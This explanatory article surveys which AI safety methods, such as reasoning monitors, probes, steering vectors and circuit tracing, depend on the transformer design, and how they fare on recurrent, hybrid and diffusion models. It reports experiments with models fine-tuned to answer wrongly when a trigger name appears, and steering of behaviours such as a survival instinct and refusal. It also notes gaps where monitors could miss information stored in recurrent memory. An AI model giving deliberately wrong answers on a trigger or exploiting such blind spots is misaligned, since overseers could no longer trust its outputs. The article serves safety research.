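# Which AI safety methods depend on the transformer language model, and which would carry over to other designs

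## How a transformer language model works, and what safety methods take from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and estimates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The dominant design for them is the transformer, which a team based mostly at Google published in 2017.

AI safety researchers want to know whether AI systems will do what their developers intend, and to catch or correct them when they won't. They read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, look for patterns in its internal numbers, train it on human judgements and test it. Most of this work has been on transformer language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that researchers developed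 and evaluated the methods it covers predominantly on transformers that write text one piece at a time. If future AI systems have a different design, some safety methods may stop working while others still work, depending on which features of the transformer each one relies on.

### From a prompt to the next word

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows the prompt "Data visualization empowers" through GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in this case "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training, and adds information about the token's position to preserve word order.

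These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

Take the last token, "powers". On its own it could be a noun, as in "world powers", or a verb. To predict what follows, the model needs the information that "em" came just before it and that the subject of the sentence is data visualization. Attention fetches this. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "powers" with the key at every position so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

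$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the query, $k_s$ is the key, $d$ is the length of those two vectors, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so information flows only from left to right. Each layer runs many of these comparisons side by side, and each one is an attention head.

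*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to that vector, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write it like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

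$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through that layer, after attention has added its output. Across the whole stack, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers added.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so researchers can look for the same fact at many depths. Because the stream is a plain sum, they can also calculate how much a single attention head contributed to it. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This leaves room for different layers to pass information along without interfering with each other. A single number in the stream need not mean anything by itself,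 because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore tend to look for meaning in directions through the space, each of which can involve all of the numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random, and a rule such as top-k limits it to the few most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the process for each new token until the answer is complete. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and models that "reason" also use it to write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer.

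The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the text. Because the weights are fixed, the model could rebuild the cache from the text alone, so each pass needs only the visible tokens from earlier passes.

### Four things that share one name

The phrase "transformer language model" covers at least four separate things: the layers, the loop that generates text, the pretraining on human writing, and the way companies deploy the finished model. An engineer can change any of these and leave the others mostly alone. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses "architecture" for the whole computation a model performs when it runs, which includes the layers and the loop but not pretraining or deployment.

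Start with the layers. Mamba, a design from 2023, replaces attention and keeps the loop: it still writes one token after another, from left to right. It is a recurrent model, meaning that it carries information forward in a state of fixed size and updates that state at each token. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, set out the general form of the update, which in slightly different letters is

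$$s_i = A_i s_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i s_i + D_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $s_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. In Mamba the matrices depend on the current input, so the model can hold on to some tokens and let others fade.

A transformer can look back at any earlier token, but the memory it needs to do this grows with the text. A recurrent model compresses the past into a fixed amount of space, which *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes as more memory-efficient but also more lossy. In Sieber and colleagues' mathematical formulation, standard attention can also be written as a recurrent model, but only with a state of infinite size.

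Language models that replace attention with a recurrent layer typically keep the residual connections around it, so a model can have a residual stream without any attention heads. A safety method that needs only the residual stream is therefore much more likely to carry over to these models than one that needs attention heads.

Some leading models already combine recurrent layers with attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven high scorers among open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) as of September 2026. Five of them (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen3.8 models) mix the two, each with about three recurrent layers for every attention layer. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), models mix them because recurrent layers keep track of long texts efficiently, while attention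 retrieves exact details that are hard to compress.

All eleven models keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens, so attention is unlikely to disappear soon. But a safety method that needs attention in every layer already runs into problems on five of them. The list covers only open models, so it doesn't show what the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use.

Some designs change the loop that writes one token at a time. A text diffusion model drafts a block of tokens at once and revises it over several steps. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, does this with the same base transformer as Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time. A latent-reasoning model carries out several steps of reasoning in vectors, without writing words between them. A looped transformer is closer to the standard design, but it runs the same layers several times before it produces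 a token, so it can do more computation between visible words.

Pretraining on human text is separate from both the architecture and the left-to-right loop. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, so it starts out with a human vocabulary and much of what people have written about the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero has neither, because it learned chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself. A transformer trained only on chess moves would still have attention, a residual stream and a left-to-right loop, but it couldn't explain a move in English.

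When companies deploy a model, they generally keep its weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, fixed between releases. The software around an agent usually saves text notes to carry information from one session to the next, and agents that work in teams usually exchange text messages. The network doesn't require any of these practices. A developer could give the same transformer a memory made of vectors, or let its weights change as it works.

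Whether a method works "beyond transformers" therefore depends on which part of the design changes. A lab that moved from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma would keep attention and the residual stream but lose token-by-token writing, while a lab that moved to Mamba would lose attention but keep token-by-token writing. A method could easily fail after one move and work after the other. The parts aren't fully independent, because changing one can force a change in another. Because DiffusionGemma doesn't write token by token, for example, its attention runs in both directions across the draft, so that later words can influence earlier ones.

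### What the safety methods use

Safety methods fall roughly into five families. In monitoring of written reasoning, a person or a second model checks the chain of thought for signs of misuse or bad intent, on the theory that long stretches of reasoning have to pass through the text. A second family works with activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact about the model from the activations, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to them to change what the model does. In circuit tracing, researchers look for the heads, MLPs and connections that together produce a behaviour. In preference training, people or another model judge alternative answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In behavioural testing, testers give the system inputs and examine the outputs.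 This includes red-teaming, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour.

Going only by how these methods work, each seems to draw on a different mix of the four properties.

| Family | Layers | Generation loop | Pretraining on text | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Nothing obvious | Intermediate steps that come out as readable tokens | Reasoning in a language people know | Notes and messages in text, if the monitor covers them |
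| Reading and steering activations | A vector at a known place in the network | Usually a particular token at which to read or add the vector | Concepts that people can name | Weights that match the ones researchers studied |
| Tracing circuits | Attention heads, and a stream that sums their outputs | One next token whose probability needs explaining | Concepts that people can name | Weights that match the ones researchers studied |
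| Training on preferences | Nothing obvious | In many versions, a probability for a whole answer | A starting model whose answers people can compare | Weights that stay as training left them |
| Behavioural testing | Nothing | Nothing beyond a final output | Shared language, when the test is a written question | A system that stays the same after the test |

Some of these entries probably overstate how much a method needs the transformer. Methods are usually described in terms of the systems their users had, and some of these methods are older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to a run of papers that began around 2015, two years before the transformer appeared, and research on circuits started with image-recognition networks that had no attention heads. The residual stream may be little more than a convenience for probes. It supplies a vector for every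 token at every layer, but a recurrent state is also a vector, and a classifier can be trained on that too. Circuit tracing seems to depend more on the transformer, at least in the form researchers now use on language models, because the components it traces are largely attention heads and MLPs.

Safety methods also have requirements that are easy to miss. An autoregressive model can provide the probability of a whole answer with little extra computation, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order, and a preference-training method can rely on this without anyone thinking of it as an assumption about design. Behavioural test results remain valid only if the system hasn't changed since the test, which is easy to overlook because behavioural testing uses nothing inside the network and so looks the most likely of the five methods to carry over. If a model kept learning from its users,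 developers would have to keep testing it.

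## Reading and steering activations: probes, steering vectors and sparse features

Most tools for reading activations rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, which Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. If $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the model's behavior toward the concept. There is a lot of evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, but there are several counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

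The hypothesis that models store meaning as directions in their activations does not involve attention, so methods that rely on this hypothesis should work on other designs that also store meaning this way.

### How researchers build the tools

To make a linear probe, researchers collect inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run the model on each input, record the activation $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer and token, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

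$$p = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

matches the labels, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from zero to one. The model itself doesn't change. A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may never use it.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found "brain activity" related to emotions.) A probe's success on a new architecture is therefore much more convincing if it clearly beats the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

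A steering vector comes from contrasting prompts. Researchers run the model on examples that show a behavior $z$ and on examples that show its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

The second formula describes the intervention. As the model generates text, the software multiplies the vector by a number $\alpha$, which sets its strength and sign, and adds the result to the residual stream.

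The logit lens turns an intermediate activation into words. It takes the output matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses after its last layer to score every token, and applies it early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before the output matrix. In a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, the lens might show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and in first place at the end. The catch is that the vector at layer 6 may not be in the format that the output matrix expects. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned translation at each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, which researchers train until the resulting prediction is close to the model's final one. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a small change in $h_\ell$ has on the model's last layer, at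 the current position and all later ones. It picks up what an activation will eventually make the model more likely to write, which need not be the next word.

Sparse autoencoders exist because a network seems to store more concepts than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. If that is right, many directions share the same numbers and have to be pulled apart. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

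$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, which penalizes inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by looking at which inputs switch it on.

All of these tools need a vector at a known place in the network, and all but the lenses need the network to store meanings roughly as directions. The lenses instead need a path from the vector to the vocabulary. The residual stream provides one because the output matrix converts its final total into a score for each token.

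### The first test on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried steering, the tuned lens and probes on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. ("RNN" stands for recurrent neural network.) The AI conference AAAI published the work in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

The steering experiments compared Mamba, at 2.8 billion parameters, with BTLM, a transformer of 3 billion, and RWKV version 5 with a Llama 2 chat model, both at 7 billion. The comparison between Mamba and BTLM is cleaner because both models were trained on the same text corpus. The prompts were two-choice questions written to bring out seven behaviors, such as sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

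Steering worked on the recurrent models, but only modestly. The largest change in Mamba was 0.15, in the probability of a survival-instinct answer, while the largest in BTLM was 0.2, for hallucination. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviors but more consistently, since Llama 2's behavior sometimes shifted in the wrong direction when the researchers increased the steering strength. These figures come from whichever layer worked best for each behavior, so they are at the upper end of the steering effects for all four models.

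Recurrent models also offer a second place to steer, the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages on the state,

$$v^{\mathrm{state}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

and found that adding it changed the models' answers too. Steering the state and the residual stream together generally worked slightly better than either alone, though by less than the sum of the two effects. This may be because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. State steering is convenient in one respect: the researchers added a vector once, at the last token before the reply, and the state carried it forward. A vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English" led RWKV to answer a request for a story about dogs in French.

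The team trained tuned lenses on Mamba at three sizes, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on RWKV version 4 at 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input word. Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, so a vector that has barely changed since the input decodes to the input. This problem is specific to those models and has little to do with recurrence, but it could easily have been mistaken for a failure of the method to transfer.

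The probing experiment matters most for safety. The researchers fine-tuned eleven versions each of Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the eleven tasks, the results were:

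| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The last two methods look for a truth direction without labels. When the researchers trained contrast-consistent search on both characters' prompts, it dropped to 0.54 in both models, close to guessing.

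On hard addition problems with Bob in the prompt, Mamba's own answers scored 0.31, well below chance, because it had been trained to get them wrong. A logistic-regression probe on its activations scored 0.72, so the correct answer could often be read from the activations even though the model gave a different one. Scores varied widely by task. Sentiment questions averaged 0.92 in both models, while modular arithmetic and squaring scored about 0.5 in both. Paulo and colleagues also built a detector to identify when a prompt had switched from Alice to Bob. It did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe used) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

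The probes had much the same strengths and weaknesses in both designs, which is good evidence that they don't depend on attention. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because none of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Mamba and BTLM were trained on the same text.

These recurrent models still write one token at a time, unlike text diffusion models such as LLaDA-8B-Instruct. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering changes how often LLaDA-8B-Instruct refuses requests. The study also applied vectors computed in English to Chinese, and vice versa. The results suggest that the model uses some of the same features for refusal in both languages.

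### Reading the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues probed Mamba's residual stream but not its recurrent state. That state is the model's memory of earlier text, so a monitor that can't read it could miss information stored for later use.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a sparse autoencoder for the state. Most of the work used Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models whose recurrent layers have a design called Gated DeltaNet. The state there is a matrix, and each token updates it by the rule

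$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything already in memory. The part in brackets removes some of what the model had stored under the key $k_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strong the update is. The last term writes a new value $v_t$ under that key. A later token reads the memory with a query, much as a query in attention picks out earlier keys.

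Young's features are each the product of two vectors, $v_i w_i^\top$, so they have the same shape as the model's own write, and a researcher can swap one in to test its effect. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could flatten the matrix into one long vector, but its features wouldn't have this shape. The main test replaces one real write with the matching feature and lets the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, this disturbed the final prediction less than deleting the write did. Beating deletion is a modest standard, however, and at the median position deletion was only 1.55 times as disruptive as the swap.

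Young also derived a formula that connects the state to the vocabulary, much as a lens does for the residual stream. If someone adds a small amount of a feature to memory at position $t_0$, the change in a token's score at a later position $t$ is roughly

$$\Delta \ell_{\mathrm{tok}} \approx G_{t_0 \to t}\,\langle w_i, q_t\rangle\,\langle v_i, W_U[\mathrm{tok}]\rangle$$

$G$ is the product of all the forget gates in between, so it measures how much of the edit survives. The second factor is how well the later query $q_t$ matches the feature, and the third is how well the feature's content matches that token's row in the output matrix. For the eight features Young checked, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. Young also used the formula to choose a steering direction, then wrote that direction into three consecutive memory positions at three times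 the normal strength. Tokens the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

How well this method transfers depends on how a model writes to memory. The swap test also worked on Mamba-2 at 370 million parameters, beating deletion 88.1% of the time, but the formula and the steering edits failed there. Within the Qwen family, the method got worse as the models got bigger. The typical match between a feature and the nearest real write, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. On the 4-billion model, the swap did no better than chance. Young attributes that failure to the training recipe, which may be right, but for now the method works only on small models, not the larger ones a safety team would most want to read.

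### When a network stores meaning by size

These methods all assume that a network represents different meanings as different directions in its activations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for which that isn't true.

Researchers trained gated recurrent units, a recurrent design from 2014, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The network's state after the last symbol must therefore contain the whole sequence. The researchers first looked for a separate set of directions in the state for each position in the sequence. They tested each set by replacing that part of the state with the same part from a different sequence and checking whether the right symbol changed. This worked every time in a network with a 1,024-number state,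 18% of the time with 256 numbers, and essentially never with 64. A second search, for directions that stand for pairs of neighboring symbols, succeeded at 256 numbers but also failed at 64. Yet the 64-number network repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so its state must have stored them in a form that neither search found.

The small networks gave every symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by size:

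$$h \approx s_1\, e(i_1) + s_2\, e(i_2) + s_3\, e(i_3) + \dots \qquad \text{with } s_1 \gg s_2 \gg s_3$$

Here $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the symbol in position $j$. Suppose each scale is a tenth of the one before. Then the sequence b, d, a becomes $e(b) + 0.1\,e(d) + 0.01\,e(a)$. The b term is the largest, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts $e(b)$ from the state, which leaves d as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network peels off one layer at a time. To test this, they changed single symbols by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position. This worked 87% of the time on the 64-number network, and 21% of the time when they removed most of the position-dependent scaling.

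A linear probe for "the third symbol is c" fails on such a state because c points the same way in every position. A more flexible MLP probe also failed to recover the sequence in one go. Only probes that peeled off the layers in order succeeded. Someone who used standard probes would have concluded that the network hadn't stored the sequence, even though it then reproduced the sequence correctly.

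It's unclear how worrying this is for larger models. The onion was the only solution in networks of the two smallest sizes, which had to fit nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position into a few dozen numbers. It suits a list that the network will read out in order, but it would be useless for looking up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers or modern recurrent models.

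On the other hand, a large language model also has far more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so it may face a similar shortage of space. The forget gates in modern recurrent layers could produce something similar, since they shrink memories more as they age. Paulo and colleagues' results show that at least some information about truth lies along directions in Mamba's residual stream, but this doesn't establish how its state stores a long list. Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote in a 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread that if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board" for the field. In practice, probes would probably keep working on the linear concepts and fail to detect the rest, and a safety team might not notice the failure.

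### Sparse features in images and DNA

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes examples of steering through visual features with CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that turn images into vectors. Both are usually transformers, so the examples test the method on a different kind of data more than on a different architecture.

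Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, differs from transformer language models in both architecture and training data. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they use learned filters to combine each position with those around it, though it also has a few attention layers. It was trained on DNA instead of text. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the institute on the model, and Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discusses the company's genomics work in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Some of the sparse features in Evo 2 matched things biologists had already named, including the boundaries between the parts of a gene kept in its final message and the parts the cell cuts out, elements of protein structure, and stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

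This is probably the best evidence that sparse features don't depend on human text or on a network made mainly of attention. It also shows that human text helps by supplying familiar categories for labeling features. Here, researchers could label the features because biology had already supplied the categories. The model would use a feature for something no biologist has described just as it uses the others, but the feature would look like noise to researchers. The same problem could come up with any system that learns mostly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did.

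### Single neurons and the layers they sit in

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons (the individual numbers in the middle of an MLP) seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and the median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In 2026, several groups re-examined whether single neurons can be interpreted.

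Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

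In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that would activate a neuron from random text.

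In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

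There is a good theoretical reason to think that some of this depends on the type of layer. An MLP applies its nonlinear step to each number separately, which sets individual numbers apart from other directions in activation space. Nothing does this in the residual stream. If this is what makes neurons readable, they should stay readable in any network that keeps its MLPs, even if it changes or replaces attention.

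The evidence so far fits. Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, which mixes recurrent layers with attention. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably mixes them too, since the Qwen3.5 models before it and the Qwen3.8 models after it do. Cammarata's clearest case is InceptionV1, an older convolutional network for images that has no attention. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Interpretability here evidently depends a great deal on details of the architecture, but not on attention.

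The recurrent layers are harder to label than MLP neurons. As Shone and Dunlap describe it, an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, in varying amounts, so one label can cover everything it does. A Gated DeltaNet layer computes a new key and value for every token, so it has no fixed vector to label, which is part of why Young had to learn a dictionary. The original Mamba is an even less clear case, because it has no separate MLP blocks. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the neuron work to transfer directly, "perhaps until a fully recurrent architecture is the norm." A fully recurrent model that kept its MLPs might still have readable neurons, but nobody could read its memory.

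The neuron findings have critics too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep error from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining a single token would take that many labels. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Goodfire's results could therefore look cleaner partly because of the mixture-of-experts design, though inneratom-ai hasn't run that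 check on the model Goodfire used.

### Translating activations into English

Labeling thousands of features or neurons is slow, so some newer methods use a language model to describe an activation directly. Patchscopes, from 2024, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The second run might have the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation inserted at the question mark. The model continues the pattern by naming what the activation represents. However, it was never trained to handle inserted activations and may misinterpret them.

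LatentQA and activation oracles deal with this by fine-tuning a second model to answer questions about activations. Researchers train it on activations whose content they know, such as those recorded when a prompt tells the original model to sound triumphant. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use text as the middle stage, instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of numbered features.

Barez and colleagues note that the describing model usually starts as a copy of the model under study, and that this tends to work better than starting from another model. Using a copy requires more of the system than a probe does. The system must accept a vector inserted partway through its computation, which a recurrent or looped model could do, and it must also produce human language. A copy of Evo 2 could only produce DNA sequences. Researchers could train an ordinary language model to describe Evo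 2's activations, but they would lose the advantage of the copy and would need pairs of activations and descriptions to train on. In a recurrent model, a describing model that receives only the residual stream will not describe the rest of the memory.

It is also unclear how much of what these methods report comes from the activations themselves. A model that describes activations can sometimes guess the original prompt from an activation and then answer using only the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which models solved the standard tests without access to the activations, and another in which activation-reading tools did not help AI agents predict a model's behavior any better than they could from its transcripts. For now, a fluent description of a new architecture's activations shouldn't count for much by itself.

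### Do different networks learn the same things?

A more optimistic view is that these differences should matter little, because networks trained on similar tasks develop similar representations regardless of architecture. The strong version, known as the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that these representations converge toward a single shared form. If that were true, researchers might be able to align two models' activations and reuse existing probes, features and labels.

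Barez and colleagues distinguish this claim from a weaker one, that different networks arrive at similar algorithms and features but may encode them differently. The weaker claim has decent support, since researchers keep finding similar features and patterns in different models. The stronger claim rests mostly on measures of similarity between sets of activations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Csordás and colleagues found a small-scale counterexample to the stronger claim. In networks with the same design, task and training data, the large ones stored position by direction, while the smallest stored it by magnitude.

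A poor match between the sparse features of a transformer and those of a recurrent model is weak evidence that the models differ, because autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce features that match poorly. When Young trained several autoencoders on one model, changing only the random starting point, fewer than 1% of individual features matched closely between autoencoders, although the number of features of each type stayed about the same.

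Most of these tools don't need the strong claim. Paulo and colleagues took questions that earlier researchers had written for transformers, ran them through the new models, and computed new probes and steering vectors from the results. They didn't transfer any vectors from transformers to Mamba. This method works if the same examples bring out the same concept in both models, which they probably do when both have learned from human writing. Once the examples exist, a new probe or steering vector takes little work. A new sparse autoencoder takes much more, because someone has to train one at every location of interest and then label its features again.

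## Tracing circuits: methods built around attention

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a fact, but not how the model arrived at it or whether the fact affects the answer. To find out, researchers trace circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that together produce one behavior. A researcher who identifies a circuit claims that its components account for most of the behavior and that each has a specific function. Researchers usually test this claim with activation patching.

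### How activation patching works

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives this example of a standard task: "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The next word should be "Rebecca", the indirect object. To see which components produce it, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. On the clean run, the model reads the sentence as it stands, and the researcher saves its activations.
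2. On the corrupted run, the second "Mark" becomes "Rebecca", so the right answer is now "Mark".
3. On the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes as normal.

Let $D$ be the model's score for "Rebecca" minus its score for "Mark". The effect of the patch is

$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

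Suppose $D$ is 3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 0 on the patched run. Then $r$ is 0.5, so copying one activation restored half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Researchers also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones make the model's answer worse. If they replace every activation outside a proposed circuit this way and the model still answers correctly, the circuit is enough for the task.

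In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "Mark", several heads detect that the name has already appeared. Some of these are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pass the information to the last word, "to", where it makes later heads attend less to "Mark". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Rebecca", and copy it into the prediction. A few negative name mover heads instead lower the score for "Rebecca".

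With this map already available, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the three main name movers by patching in about seven minutes on a CPU. But the results of patching depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that one induction head ranks second among all heads when the corrupted prompt has three different names. When the corrupted prompt only swaps names, as in the example above, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. The original and corrupted prompts then both repeat a name, so the heads that detect repetition probably behave similarly on both.

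### What is specific to attention

The formula for $r$ does not involve attention. Patching needs a network with intermediate values that a researcher can save and overwrite, and two inputs that differ in a known way. Many of the practices researchers use alongside patching are less general.

Before running any experiment, researchers can see from an attention pattern where information could have moved. They can also easily block the route from one word to another through a head by setting a single attention score to minus infinity, which is called attention knock-out. But attention patterns can mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) picked out heads in Pythia, a family of open transformers, whose attention patterns looked like those of name movers. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on the indirect-object task by 7 percentage points, while switching off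 a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. The apparent name movers mattered only in combination with other heads. When the S-inhibition heads were switched off as well, accuracy fell by 53 points.

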